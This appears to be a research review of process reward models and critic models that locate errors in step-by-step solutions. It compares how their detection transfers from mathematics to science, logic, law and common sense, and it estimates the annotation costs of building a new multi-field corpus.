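Running a critic several times on each item can also help, and costs far less than labelling more solutions. In a worked example by Miller with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question reduces the smallest detectable gap between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Averaging evens out variation in a model's answers to the same question, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

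### The labelling budget

With 750 solutions for each combination of five fields and three levels, the corpus would have 11,250 items. Three annotators per item would take 5,625 hours if each needed ten minutes, as an LSR-Ben annotator did. At Hard2Verify's two and a half hours per solution, the total would be about 28,000 hours. Time spent on discarded solutions would raise the lower figure to about 6,600 hours if 15% of solutions failed to produce a usable label, and to about 8,000 if 30% did.

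Pay varies even more than time. Sun and colleagues paid the equivalent of $12 an hour, above the minimum wage in their country. *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing from Mercor, which recruits people to train and test AI models, offers $50 to $60 for someone at about master's level. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* lists $80 to $90 for a specialist to design and review test questions. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were advertising $400 for civil rights attorneys.

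In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate on 4 December 2026 for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from 24 dollars on one platform to 300 on another. These jobs vary in difficulty, and advertised rates may differ from what people earn.

The table shows what the labelling would cost if everyone earned the same rate:

| Rate per hour (dollars) | Example | Cost of 5,625 hours (dollars) | Cost of 28,125 hours (dollars) |
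|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | LSR-Ben annotator | 68,000 | 340,000 |
| 55 | generalist | 310,000 | 1.5 million |
| 85 | geophysicist | 480,000 | 2.4 million |
| 300 | law, medicine and finance on the best-paying platform | 1.7 million | 8.4 million |
| 400 | civil rights attorney | 2.3 million | 11.3 million |

A more realistic budget would use different hourly rates for different fields. At $300 an hour for pharmacology and law and $85 for the other three fields, the labelling would cost about $1 million at the faster pace and $4.8 million at the slower one. These totals exclude platform fees, model use, discarded solutions and the time to write the matched items.

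Two changes would reduce annotation time without changing the labels much. First, once two annotators agree, a third can't change the majority, so the third needs to read only the solutions on which the first two disagree. All three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the solutions in LSR-Ben. If the first two agreed that often from the start, the average item would take 2.24 readings instead of three. Second, the matched items might need only one reviewer each, because the writer already knows where the error is. Together, the changes would reduce the 5,625 hours to about 3,400. But agreement in LSR-Ben may have been lower before the annotators discussed their labels, in which case the reduction would be smaller.

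The slower procedure could also be limited to the hard level, where labels are most likely to be wrong. Spending two and a half hours on each hard solution and half an hour on each of the others would take about 13,000 hours, less than half the larger total.

Other cuts would limit what the corpus can show. Detecting only gaps of at least 15 points would require about 165 flawed solutions per cell and reduce the work by more than half. Covering three fields at two levels would take 2,250 hours at the faster pace. For a first test of transfer, cutting fields would probably be better than shrinking cells, because a small gap between two fields could go unnoticed with smaller cells.

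### Using models to help annotators

Models could shorten the work further, but their suggestions may also influence the labels, and the evidence so far is mixed. Dekoninck and colleagues began showing their judges o4-mini's list of possible problems and found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with the model. In AgentProcessBench, annotators who saw suggested labels agreed with each other slightly more often than new annotators without suggestions agreed with the original labels. Pandit and colleagues let their annotators use language models, the internet and mathematical software, but only as aids.

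With Wang and colleagues' prompt, the model names the step where each error occurs, describes the mistake, rates its severity and quotes the passage. An annotator can check these suggestions faster than they can search the whole solution, but an annotator who checked only the suggestions would overlook every error the model had missed. On Hard2Verify, even GPT-5.4 missed roughly a fifth of the wrong steps. Labels made this way would mark those steps as correct, and a better critic would lose points for finding the errors.

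Annotators could avoid this by labelling each solution themselves before seeing a model's suggestions. The suggestions would then catch oversights but save little time. If the budget required suggestions from the start, the builders could withhold them for a random tenth of the items. At the faster pace, three annotators would need about 560 hours for this tenth. If they found more errors there than in the rest, the suggestions were probably making them less careful.

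### Keeping the corpus useful

A public corpus becomes less useful as its items enter training data. Pandit and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing recent olympiad problems, all made public between July 2024 and July 2025. By December 2026, even the newest had been public for more than 16 months, so current models may have trained on the problems and their official solutions. This could help them check other solutions to the same problems, even though most have no short answer to memorize.

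A corpus can also become too easy for newer models even if they weren't trained on it, as may have happened with the Lojban arguments in FindTheFlaws. Recchia and colleagues point out that such a dataset can still test whether an oversight method helps a weaker judge, because the judge doesn't have to be the newest model. But methods tested on errors that the strongest models still miss may be more likely to work with future models.

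No study seems to have measured how quickly annotated errors leak into training data, or whether a renewed edition of such a dataset gives comparable scores. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that new solutions may matter more than new problems, since stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. The builders could therefore replace the strong models' solutions each year with ones from newer models. That would mean labelling 3,750 items, or 1,875 hours of work at the faster pace. They would also need to run new critics on the old secret items to tell whether a change in scores came from the critics or from the new solutions.

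The problems would still need renewing because of leaks. This is easy for some formal problems, since a program can generate new ones and compute the answers, as in *SPARK*. No such program exists for contract law, but a lawyer could change the wording of an offer or the order of the letters in a matched item and then check that the solution is still flawed. Even small changes would help show whether a critic had understood the rule or only remembered the case.

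## How detection changes from mathematics to other fields

No corpus keeps difficulty, length and error type the same in every field, so researchers have compared checkers on existing datasets. PRMs trained on mathematics do much worse in other fields. General language models usually do worse too, but their drop is smaller, and it is harder to tell how much of it is due to the field.

### Mathematics and nine other fields

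The broadest comparison uses LSR-Ben, for which Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 model-written solutions, about 400 in each of nine fields. Roughly half are flawed. The physics, chemistry, biology and computer science questions come from MMLU-Pro, and the other five fields are kinds of logical reasoning:

- **Deductive:** problems that formal logic can settle without any outside knowledge.
- **Inductive:** artificial puzzles about the rule that turns one list of numbers into another.
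- **Abductive:** artificial puzzles that ask for the deepest cause of an observation.
- **Analogical:** a choice between four short stories, one of which best matches a given story.
- **Mixed:** questions that may need several kinds of reasoning.

Three annotators marked the first error in each solution and its type, and had up to two rounds to resolve disagreements.

The table gives F1 scores for 13 PRMs and 11 language models. The language models ran without extended thinking, the long reasoning that many of them can do before answering.

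| PRM | Process-Bench | LSR-Ben | Language model | Process-Bench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | 73.6 | 28.8 | GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 | Kimi-K2 | 75.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 | Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 36.7 |
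| FoVer-Qwen2.5-7B | 51.5 | 23.5 | Gemma-3-27B | 60.7 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-SCAN-Pro-7B | 64.7 | 19.8 | Qwen3-8B | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM800K-7B | 56.5 | 18.7 | Qwen3-14B | 59.4 | 34.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 40.8 | 17.5 | Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 29.3 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 51.9 | 16.6 | Gemma-3-12B | 55.1 | 25.2 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 41.9 | 16.1 | Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6 | 22.3 |
| Llemma-MetaMath-7B | 34.8 | 13.2 | | | |
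| Llemma-OPRM-7B | 45.9 | 9.3 | | | |

Every checker scored lower on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench, but the PRMs' scores generally dropped more. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B beat GPT-5.5 by almost six points in mathematics but trailed it by almost 13 on LSR-Ben. A ProcessBench score is therefore a poor guide to which checker to use in another field. VersaPRM, which is trained on many subjects, was among the weaker PRMs in mathematics but came second on LSR-Ben.

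### What the checkers get wrong

A checker can fail on a flawed solution by missing the first error or by flagging a sound step before it. Sun and colleagues counted both kinds of failure for the four best PRMs and the four best language models. On average, the PRMs missed the first error in 52.7% of flawed solutions and flagged an earlier step in 22.7%. The language models missed it in 26.6% and flagged an earlier step in 28.6%.

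The PRMs missed knowledge errors, where a step relies on a false claim about the world, most often. They missed 67.2% of these, compared with 50–55% of logical errors, miscalculations and contradictions of facts given in the problem. Training mainly on mathematics could explain this, because most errors there can be found by working through the solution.

GPT-5.5 accounts for much of the models' tendency to flag too many steps. It flagged a step too early in 41.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only about 69% of sound ones. Gemini-3.8-flash was more balanced, flagging a step too early in 24.3% of flawed solutions and missing the error in 24.4%. Some early flags may mark real errors that the annotators overlooked.

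A single PRM can be too strict in one field and too lenient in another. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted only 30.5% of the sound inductive solutions. In abductive reasoning it accepted 83.2% of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 4.5% of the flawed ones. Choosing a separate threshold for each field might let it accept more of the sound inductive solutions, but it would also miss more errors.

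### Common-sense reasoning

LSR-Ben solutions are long, and capable models wrote many of them. *ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on shorter solutions from weaker models. Seven models with at most eight billion parameters answered questions such as where bees find the materials for honey. The 2,421 solutions average seven to eight steps, about the same as in ProcessBench.

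Three of the researchers, who could see the correct answer, labelled the first error and its type. Their chance-corrected agreement on a sample of 100 was 0.84. False or unverifiable claims about the world made up 42% to 63% of the errors, depending on the question set. Bad inferences made up about a third.

The table compares F1 scores on ReTraceQA with scores on ProcessBench from other studies. The last column shows what happened when Molfese and colleagues gave the language models the correct answer.

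| Checker | ProcessBench | ReTraceQA | ReTraceQA, with correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 61.4 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6 | 52.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 40.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 27.7 | – |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 16.3 | – |

GPT-4o and Llama scored almost the same on both. The PRMs and o1-mini each lost 26 to 33 points, and o1-mini, which had been far ahead in mathematics, was level with GPT-4o here. The checkers that were unusually good at mathematics for their size or generation lost most of that advantage. This drop is better evidence of poor transfer than the LSR-Ben scores, because longer solutions or stronger writers can't explain it.

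GPT-4o's equal scores don't show that it is equally skilled in both fields. Small models' mistakes are probably easier to spot, which may have offset some other difficulty.

Six of the eight language models did better when given the correct answer, and o1-mini gained 12 points. Missing knowledge may therefore explain part of its lower score. But a model can also use the correct answer simply to spot solutions whose final answer is wrong.

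### Picking answers in 14 subjects

Law and philosophy appear in neither dataset. The evidence for those fields comes from VersaPRM, which Zeng and colleagues tested by how well it picks answers to multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each of about 150 questions in 14 categories. Each PRM scored the steps of every solution, and the lowest step score became the solution's weight in a vote on the answer. The table shows selected results, with gains in percentage points over an ordinary majority vote.

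| Subject | Majority vote (%) | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Economics | 62.00 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +2.27 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
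| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |

The two mathematics PRMs helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry but made almost no difference in law, history or philosophy. A PRM can't improve on a majority vote if there are too few correct solutions to choose from, but that doesn't fully explain the result in law, where VersaPRM did make a gain.

LlamaPRM800K is the fairest comparison for VersaPRM, because Zeng and colleagues made VersaPRM by training LlamaPRM800K further on solutions in all 14 categories, labelled by a judge model. This raised the gain in law from 0.97 to 7.93 points, a difference of about ten of the 145 law questions.

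Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test, since the training questions came from the same collection and the same model wrote the solutions. The gain in mathematics also more than doubled. To check the effect of familiarity, Zeng and colleagues trained one version on only the new mathematics data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The mixed version did better in mathematics and in other subjects, so variety helped beyond familiarity with the format.

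The VersaPRM paper also reports results for a version that skipped the mathematics labels of PRM800K and started from an ordinary Llama model. This version did worse than VersaPRM in mathematics but about as well in other fields. The mathematics labels therefore seem to have added little in those fields once the PRM was trained on examples from them.

Despite its improvement in picking answers, VersaPRM is not good at finding errors. On LSR-Ben it located the first error in only about 29% of flawed solutions, averaged over the nine fields, slightly more than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which is nine times as large. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a PRM to judge whether the steps fit together instead of whether each is correct by the standards of its field, and also reports consistent gains in picking answers outside mathematics. But a step can fit its context and still state a false fact, so this approach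 may not help with the knowledge errors that PRMs most often miss.

Scoring each step may be less useful outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* compares checkers that score each step with checkers that score the whole solution. Both kinds include versions that output a score directly and versions that write out their reasoning first. Among the direct versions, step scoring beat whole-solution scoring in mathematics. Across the 14 MMLU-Pro categories the two were about equal, and the best checker overall was one that wrote out its reasoning about the whole solution.

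Part of the proposed explanation is mathematical. Suppose a solution's score is the product of its step scores. Its logarithm is then the sum of the logarithms of the step scores, so the errors in those logarithms add up. If these errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ², the expected squared error in the sum after *T* steps is *T*σ². A 14-step solution therefore has twice the expected squared error of a 7-step one. A checker that gives the whole solution a single score doesn't accumulate errors in this way.

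The evidence for this is mixed. Across subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the gain over a majority vote was −0.61 for step checkers that reason in writing, but only −0.06 for ordinary PRMs. The training data for the checkers that reason in writing was also missing many of the long solutions, because the researchers kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the existing labels.

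The study also judged checkers by whether the final answer was right, so its results support using whole-solution scoring to pick answers but don't show that it is better for finding errors.

### Formal and informal fields on LSR-Ben

LSR-Ben does not show the drop in scores from formal to informal fields that should appear if skill at checking formal reasoning fails to transfer. The table gives F1 scores by field, ordered by Gemini-3.8-flash's results. The third column gives the share of flawed solutions written by six of the stronger models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

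| Field | Average steps | Errors by stronger writers (%) | Gemini-3.8-flash | GPT-5.5 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 10.7 | 13 | 76.0 | 61.1 | 35.8 | 39.3 |
| Abductive | 13.3 | 34 | 71.3 | 54.4 | 8.5 | 40.0 |
| Computer science | 13.4 | 31 | 69.4 | 57.0 | 46.2 | 23.3 |
| Mixed | 8.0 | 25 | 69.0 | 60.6 | 36.7 | 41.0 |
| Physics | 12.6 | 32 | 67.6 | 52.7 | 48.7 | 31.0 |
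| Biology | 13.7 | 36 | 61.6 | 47.3 | 33.6 | 44.3 |
| Chemistry | 13.4 | 31 | 55.3 | 43.7 | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| Analogical | 16.6 | 31 | 55.2 | 38.6 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
| Deductive | 21.1 | 33 | 48.3 | 35.2 | 36.7 | 11.3 |

Both Gemini and GPT-5.5 did worst in deductive logic, the most formal of the nine fields. Gemini also did worse in chemistry, where nearly half the errors are miscalculations, than in biology, where few are. It averaged about 64 in both the sciences and the logical fields.

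However, the names of the fields in LSR-Ben are a poor guide to how formal they are. The "inductive" problems are artificial number puzzles with an exact rule, rather than cases of scientists drawing uncertain conclusions from evidence, and the abductive problems are also artificial puzzles. LSR-Ben has nothing as informal as a legal or philosophical argument, so it covers only part of the range from formal to informal reasoning.

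The mathematics PRM's scores follow the expected pattern more closely in the sciences, where it did best in physics and worst in biology. They don't follow it in logic, where it did best at comparing stories and worst on the abductive puzzles.

### Other differences between the fields

Gemini and GPT-5.5 tend to have lower F1 in fields with a higher average number of steps. Across the nine fields, the correlation is −0.80 for Gemini and −0.88 for GPT-5.5. With so few fields, the 95% interval for Gemini is wide, from about −0.96 to −0.29, and the correlation weakens to −0.62 without the deductive problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B the correlation is close to zero, so length doesn't explain why that model does well in some fields and badly in others.

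Gemini accepted 68.5% of sound deductive solutions and 82.8% of sound inductive ones. Length can account for most of this difference, since the deductive solutions average 19.4 steps and the inductive ones 11.7. If every solution had the average length and Gemini judged each step independently, these acceptance rates would mean it wrongly flagged 1.9% of deductive steps and 1.6% of inductive steps.

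Length explains less of the difference on flawed solutions, where Gemini located the first error in 37.3% of deductive solutions and 70.3% of inductive ones. If the error came halfway through, false alarms before it, at the same rates, would make about 19% of the deductive verdicts and 7% of the inductive ones wrong. Among the remaining solutions, Gemini would have found the error in about 46% of the deductive ones and 75% of the inductive ones.

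Gemini-3.1 did much better on the shorter formal problems in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026). It found the first unsupported step in 82.5% of 100 artificial symbolic solutions with 7 to 10 steps, while GPT-4o found it in 16.0%. These errors may have been easier to find than those in LSR-Ben, but the result makes it less likely that deduction itself is the obstacle for the strongest models.

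Wang and colleagues warn that the way a solution is split into steps distorts error rates per step. The same problem affects any comparison by length.

In all three areas they studied, Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. The six stronger models made 13% of the inductive errors and 33% of the deductive errors. Differences in which models wrote the solutions could explain some of the remaining gap between Gemini's best and worst fields, and some of the drop from ProcessBench, whose solutions all came from open models of 2024.

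LSR-Ben has no measure of how hard its problems are to solve, and difficulty can change scores by as much as a change of field does. Within ProcessBench, GPT-4o scored about 26 points lower on the hardest olympiad problems than on grade-school problems, while Gemini's scores on ProcessBench and LSR-Ben differ by about 20 points. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that changes in field, difficulty or solution format can each make reward models less reliable. Moving from ProcessBench to LSR-Ben may change all three.

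All three annotators agreed on 92.1% of the inductive solutions but only 76.2% of the deductive ones, so more of the deductive labels may be wrong, and a checker loses credit when it correctly disagrees with a wrong label. But agreement was lowest for the mixed problems, at 72.0%, and Gemini still scored 69.0 on them, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. Wrong labels also affect training. Zeng and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the solutions they used to train VersaPRM are mislabelled.

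In biology, 43.5% of the errors are knowledge errors, and a checker has little chance of finding one if it lacks the relevant knowledge. The deductive set has no such errors, so missing knowledge can't explain the low scores there.

Most mathematics problems in ProcessBench require the solver to produce an answer, while many questions in other fields offer a list of options. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compares solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with solutions to multiple-choice science questions. For several models, errors that did not affect the final answer were much more common in science. For example, a model might write down a molecule's structure incorrectly and still choose the right option. A checker that uses the final answer as a clue would therefore miss more errors in science, even if it read the steps equally well in both fields.

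Turning on extended thinking raised GPT-5.5's score from 72.7 to 80.1 on ProcessBench and from 50.1 to 58.9 on LSR-Ben, so the gap between the two benchmarks hardly changed. Gemini gained about one point or less on each. Extended thinking therefore affects a model's scores, but it doesn't explain why these two models do better in mathematics.

The smallest model in the comparison, Qwen3-4B, gained 19.5 points in mathematics but only 3.2 on LSR-Ben. Its score in abductive reasoning fell from 19.0 to 5.8. The gains were more even in larger Qwen3 models, with the 32-billion-parameter version gaining 10.6 points in mathematics and 8.7 on LSR-Ben. The small model may have learned reasoning patterns that suit mathematics problems, or it may have had trouble with LSR-Ben's longer solutions.

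### Comparing problems of similar difficulty

No published study seems to hold difficulty fixed across fields while asking checkers to locate the first error. Zhou and colleagues come closest. They measured difficulty the same way in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, but asked checkers only to judge each solution as a whole.

On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between a model's accuracy as a checker and its ability to solve problems was above 0.9 in all three areas. A model that is bad at checking legal reasoning may therefore be weak at law itself. If so, teaching it more law might help more than teaching it to look for errors.

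The areas differed more on hard problems, which the models solved 10 to 30% of the time. The better checkers beat chance in mathematics, but in language reasoning, checkers scored below the 50% expected from random verdicts.

The format of the questions may be responsible. Many of the language problems offer four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When most models do worse than that, they are probably favouring a particular wrong option. A checker that favoured the same option would accept solutions that chose it and reject correct ones. The mathematics problems mostly have no options, so problems in the two areas may not be equally hard to check even when models solve them equally often.

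## Training on machine-checked errors and testing on ordinary prose

Researchers can train a model on errors from one field and see whether it gets better at finding errors in another. This tests transfer more directly than comparing finished checkers. Formal logic and machine-checked proof are attractive fields to train on because a program can label every step exactly and cheaply. If the skill carried over to fields such as law and medicine, developers would need far fewer lawyers and doctors to label training data.

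### How a solver labels each step

Kamoi and colleagues built a training set of this kind, called FoVer-40K. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote symbolic solutions to logic problems. Each problem gives facts and a hypothesis, which the model must prove, disprove or declare unknown. Qwen also wrote proofs about grade-school word problems in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. The solver Z3 checked each step of the logic solutions, and Isabelle checked each step of the proofs. The set has 20,000 steps of each kind, half of them wrong, and all the errors are natural.

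Kamoi and colleagues illustrate the checking with a small example. The facts are A → B ("if A, then B"), B → C, and A. The hypothesis is C. A model writes:

1. From A → B and A, it follows that B.
2. From B and A → B, it follows that C.

A step is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. The solver therefore looks for a counterexample, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For step 1, a counterexample would make A → B, A and "not B" all true. But if A and A → B are true, B must be true as well, which contradicts "not B". The three statements are *unsatisfiable*, meaning that they can't all be true at once, so step 1 passes.

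For step 2, the solver checks whether B, A → B and "not C" can all be true together. They can if B is true and C is false, whatever A is, so step 2 fails.

C follows from the facts, and the model's final answer is right. Step 2 fails only because it cites A → B instead of B → C. The training data contains the same kind of mistake. In one problem, Llama had to prove "not B" but cited a fact that negates a different statement, labelled BA, although another listed fact includes "not B".

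Both tools check each step separately. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so Kamoi and colleagues ran it once for each step. In each run, they marked all the other steps with "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a step without proof. A propagated error therefore counts as correct, as step 4 of the jacket solution would.

Labels can be exact even when the problem is garbled. Qwen translated the word problems into formal statements, and in one published example it makes Simon's age in 2010 equal to his current age plus 2010 − 2022 + 2005. Isabelle can still check whether each step follows from that statement. Such mistranslations may do little harm in training, where the PRM only has to learn whether a step follows from what came before.

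Finally, Kamoi and colleagues trained the same two models to answer "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, which turned them into PRMs.

### Results on ordinary prose

On ProcessBench, whose solutions are in ordinary mathematical prose, the average AUROC rose by about ten points for both models. The word problems in the training data were at grade-school level, but the gains were just as large on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, from 63.9 to 76.3 for Llama and from 73.6 to 84.5 for Qwen. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, the gains can't come just from the PRMs rejecting more steps. These results are the best evidence that training on formal errors helps a model find errors in prose, though they cover only mathematics.

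Kamoi and colleagues used only best-of-seven tests for other subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the untrained and trained models each picked one of the seven solutions.

| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| MMLU questions without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
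| Three puzzle tasks from BIG-Bench Hard | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

Llama's largest gain was in language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The logic problems in the training data involve much the same task in different wording, since they require deciding whether a hypothesis follows from given facts, although Kamoi and colleagues describe language inference as very different from that data.

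The MMLU questions are the closest of these tests to fields such as law and medicine, and scores on them did not clearly change. Kamoi and colleagues used 250 questions from each large dataset, so Llama's two-point drop is a difference of five questions, and Qwen's gain is a difference of six.

Qwen gained little from formal training on any of the three tests, but the training did not lower its score on language inference. Three existing PRMs from the Qwen 2.5 family, trained mainly on mathematics, scored between 55.2 and 56.8 on that test, slightly below the untrained model. The newer Qwen 3 4B also gained little, with its average over five tests rising from 86.5 to 87.2.

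One problem asks when Sarah could have gone to an art show, given that Lisa saw her at the office from 11am to 2pm. A solution wrongly concludes that she went between 11am and 2pm. The Llama model gave this step a score of 0.94 before training and 0.06 after.

The other problem asks for a whole number *x* with 3/5 < *x*/7 < 7/9. The solution rounds 5.444... to 5.44, which makes no difference because *x* has to be 5. The trained model treated the rounding as a mistake and lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68. The step would still pass at a threshold of 0.5, but in a best-of-seven test that ranks solutions by their lowest step score, a sound solution could rank below a worse one.

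### Machine-checked errors translated into prose

Kamoi and colleagues trained their PRM on symbolic data and then applied it to prose. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* describes a method that translates the training data into prose instead. A program takes a correct chain of logical steps and changes one of them. For most types of error, a prover confirms that the changed step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The program then recomputes the later steps to fit the mistake, and both the correct and flawed chains are translated into prose with the same names and background story.

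Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. An F1 of about 4 means the model, before this training, failed on nearly all the flawed solutions or nearly all the sound ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to judge some solutions flawed and others sound. A score of 19.2 is also too low to be useful, since the same model reached 46.9 in another study after training on PRM800K.

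The best-of-eight results are more encouraging. On the MMLU questions without mathematics, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 58.4% for Llama and from 40.9% to 45.8% for Qwen. Llama's gain contrasts with the small drop that Kamoi and colleagues found on questions from the same collection. Translation into prose may be the reason, but the two studies also made their errors differently and gave the PRMs different solutions to choose from.

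Solvers have uses besides making training data. The survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) also lists systems that run a formal tool while a model is solving a problem, and systems that translate prose steps into symbols for checking. Free prose is hard to translate faithfully. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) avoids this problem by having the model write each step twice, once in prose and once in a fixed structure that a program can pass to a prover. The prover checks the structured version, so a mistake only in the prose could go undetected.

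### Steps graded by a planner

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, took their errors from planning problems, where the task is to get from a starting state to a goal through a series of allowed actions. They used 11 kinds of problem, including stacking blocks, moving cars by ferry and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A planning program can find a shortest solution from any state, so every action can be graded. The examples in the table are invented.

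| Grade | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible in the current state | loading a car while the ferry is at another dock |
| 0.25 | possible, but puts the goal out of reach | pushing a box into a corner |
| 0.5 | forces a return to an earlier state | sailing away from a car that still needs loading |
| 0.75 | allowed, but on no shortest route | sailing to the car by way of a third dock |
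| 1 | on a shortest route | sailing straight to the car |

At each state, a program picks several actions at random, grades them and turns them into English sentences with templates. It then takes the best action and repeats until it reaches the goal. This produced 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems.

Only the lowest grade marks a step that breaks the rules. The other grades measure how much a legal step helps, so a PRM trained on them learns both efficiency and correctness. The labels in PRM800K similarly mix the two, while Z3 and Isabelle check only whether a step follows logically.

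Pisano and Navigli trained PRMs on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd, with and without planning data. They also trained an existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, further on planning data. They tested all the models on finding the first error in MR-Ben solutions. The table shows averages over biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic, before and after adding the planning data.

| Model and original data | F1 | Errors located (%) | Sound solutions accepted (%) |
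|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PRM800K | 27.6 → 33.5 | 18.9 → 26.4 | 54.3 → 48.2 |
| Llama, PRM800K | 25.9 → 35.7 | 15.8 → 25.8 | 75.9 → 59.9 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd | 4.6 → 18.4 | 2.4 → 10.6 | 98.4 → 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 28.2 → 31.8 | 17.9 → 21.4 | 75.9 → 66.2 |

F1 rose for every model. The rise in the first row was almost as large as the one on MR-Ben's mathematics problems, where F1 went from 47.5 to 53.6. But every model accepted fewer sound solutions. For Llama, the plain average of the two accuracies fell from about 46 to 43 while F1 rose by almost ten points, because F1 depends mostly on the lower accuracy. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models being stricter, which a different threshold could have achieved without new data. Comparing AUROC, or F1 with the best threshold for each PRM, would show how much of the improvement came from strictness.

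An independent test found a smaller gain. On LSR-Ben, training on planning data raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score by only 2.3 points.

### More data or a different kind of data

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. After cleaning, PRM800K provided about 350,000 training samples, and Pisano and Navigli added the same number of planning samples. The PRM with planning data therefore had twice as many samples as the one without and trained for longer, so adding more mathematics instead might have helped just as much.

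Two more PRMs would help to settle this. One would train on PRM800K plus 350,000 of Math-Shepherd's roughly 400,000 samples. The other would train on half of PRM800K plus 175,000 planning samples, to match the original amount of data. If planning data gave better results than mathematical data at both sizes, the kind of data would probably be the reason. Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison for VersaPRM, using equal amounts of mathematical and mixed training data.

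A PRM trained on planning data alone scored 12.8 outside mathematics, compared with 27.6 for one trained on PRM800K alone and 4.6 for one trained on Math-Shepherd alone. The amounts of training data were broadly similar, so planning data alone is a much poorer source than human-labelled mathematics. Pisano and Navigli had expected such a weakness, because template sentences don't read like a model's own reasoning. Planning data may still add something that PRM800K lacks, but only a comparison using training sets of equal size can show that.

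Details of training can matter as much as the data. An earlier PRM, built from the same Qwen model and PRM800K, scored 21.4 outside mathematics, 6.2 points below Pisano and Navigli's version without planning data. They attribute the gap to predicting a graded score instead of a yes or no. But when they trained Llama both ways, the graded version was only 0.6 points better. The rest of the Qwen gap may come from other choices the two teams made.

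The amount of training data seems to matter less for the formal data of Kamoi and colleagues. A random sample of 10,000 training examples worked about as well as the full set in their best-of-seven tests.

### Carrying critiques between mathematics and science

Critiques can also help a model in another field without any training. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from small models and had GPT-4o-mini name the type of mistake in each and write a short critique. They then added up to five of these critiques to a larger model's prompt before it solved a new problem. The test measures whether the larger model answers correctly, not whether it can find errors.

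They collected critiques from mathematics and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and tested each collection on both mathematics and GPQA. The first row gives the score with five ordinary solved examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problems | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Critiques from mathematics | 59.7 | 72.6 |
| Critiques from science | 58.4 | 74.4 |
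| Critiques from both | 59.5 | 74.1 |

Critiques from the other field produced about two thirds as much improvement as critiques from the same field. Wu and colleagues suggest that some mistakes occur in both fields, such as making a false assumption, forgetting a constraint or skipping a step, while others are specific to one field, such as misapplying a formula or confusing two scientific concepts.

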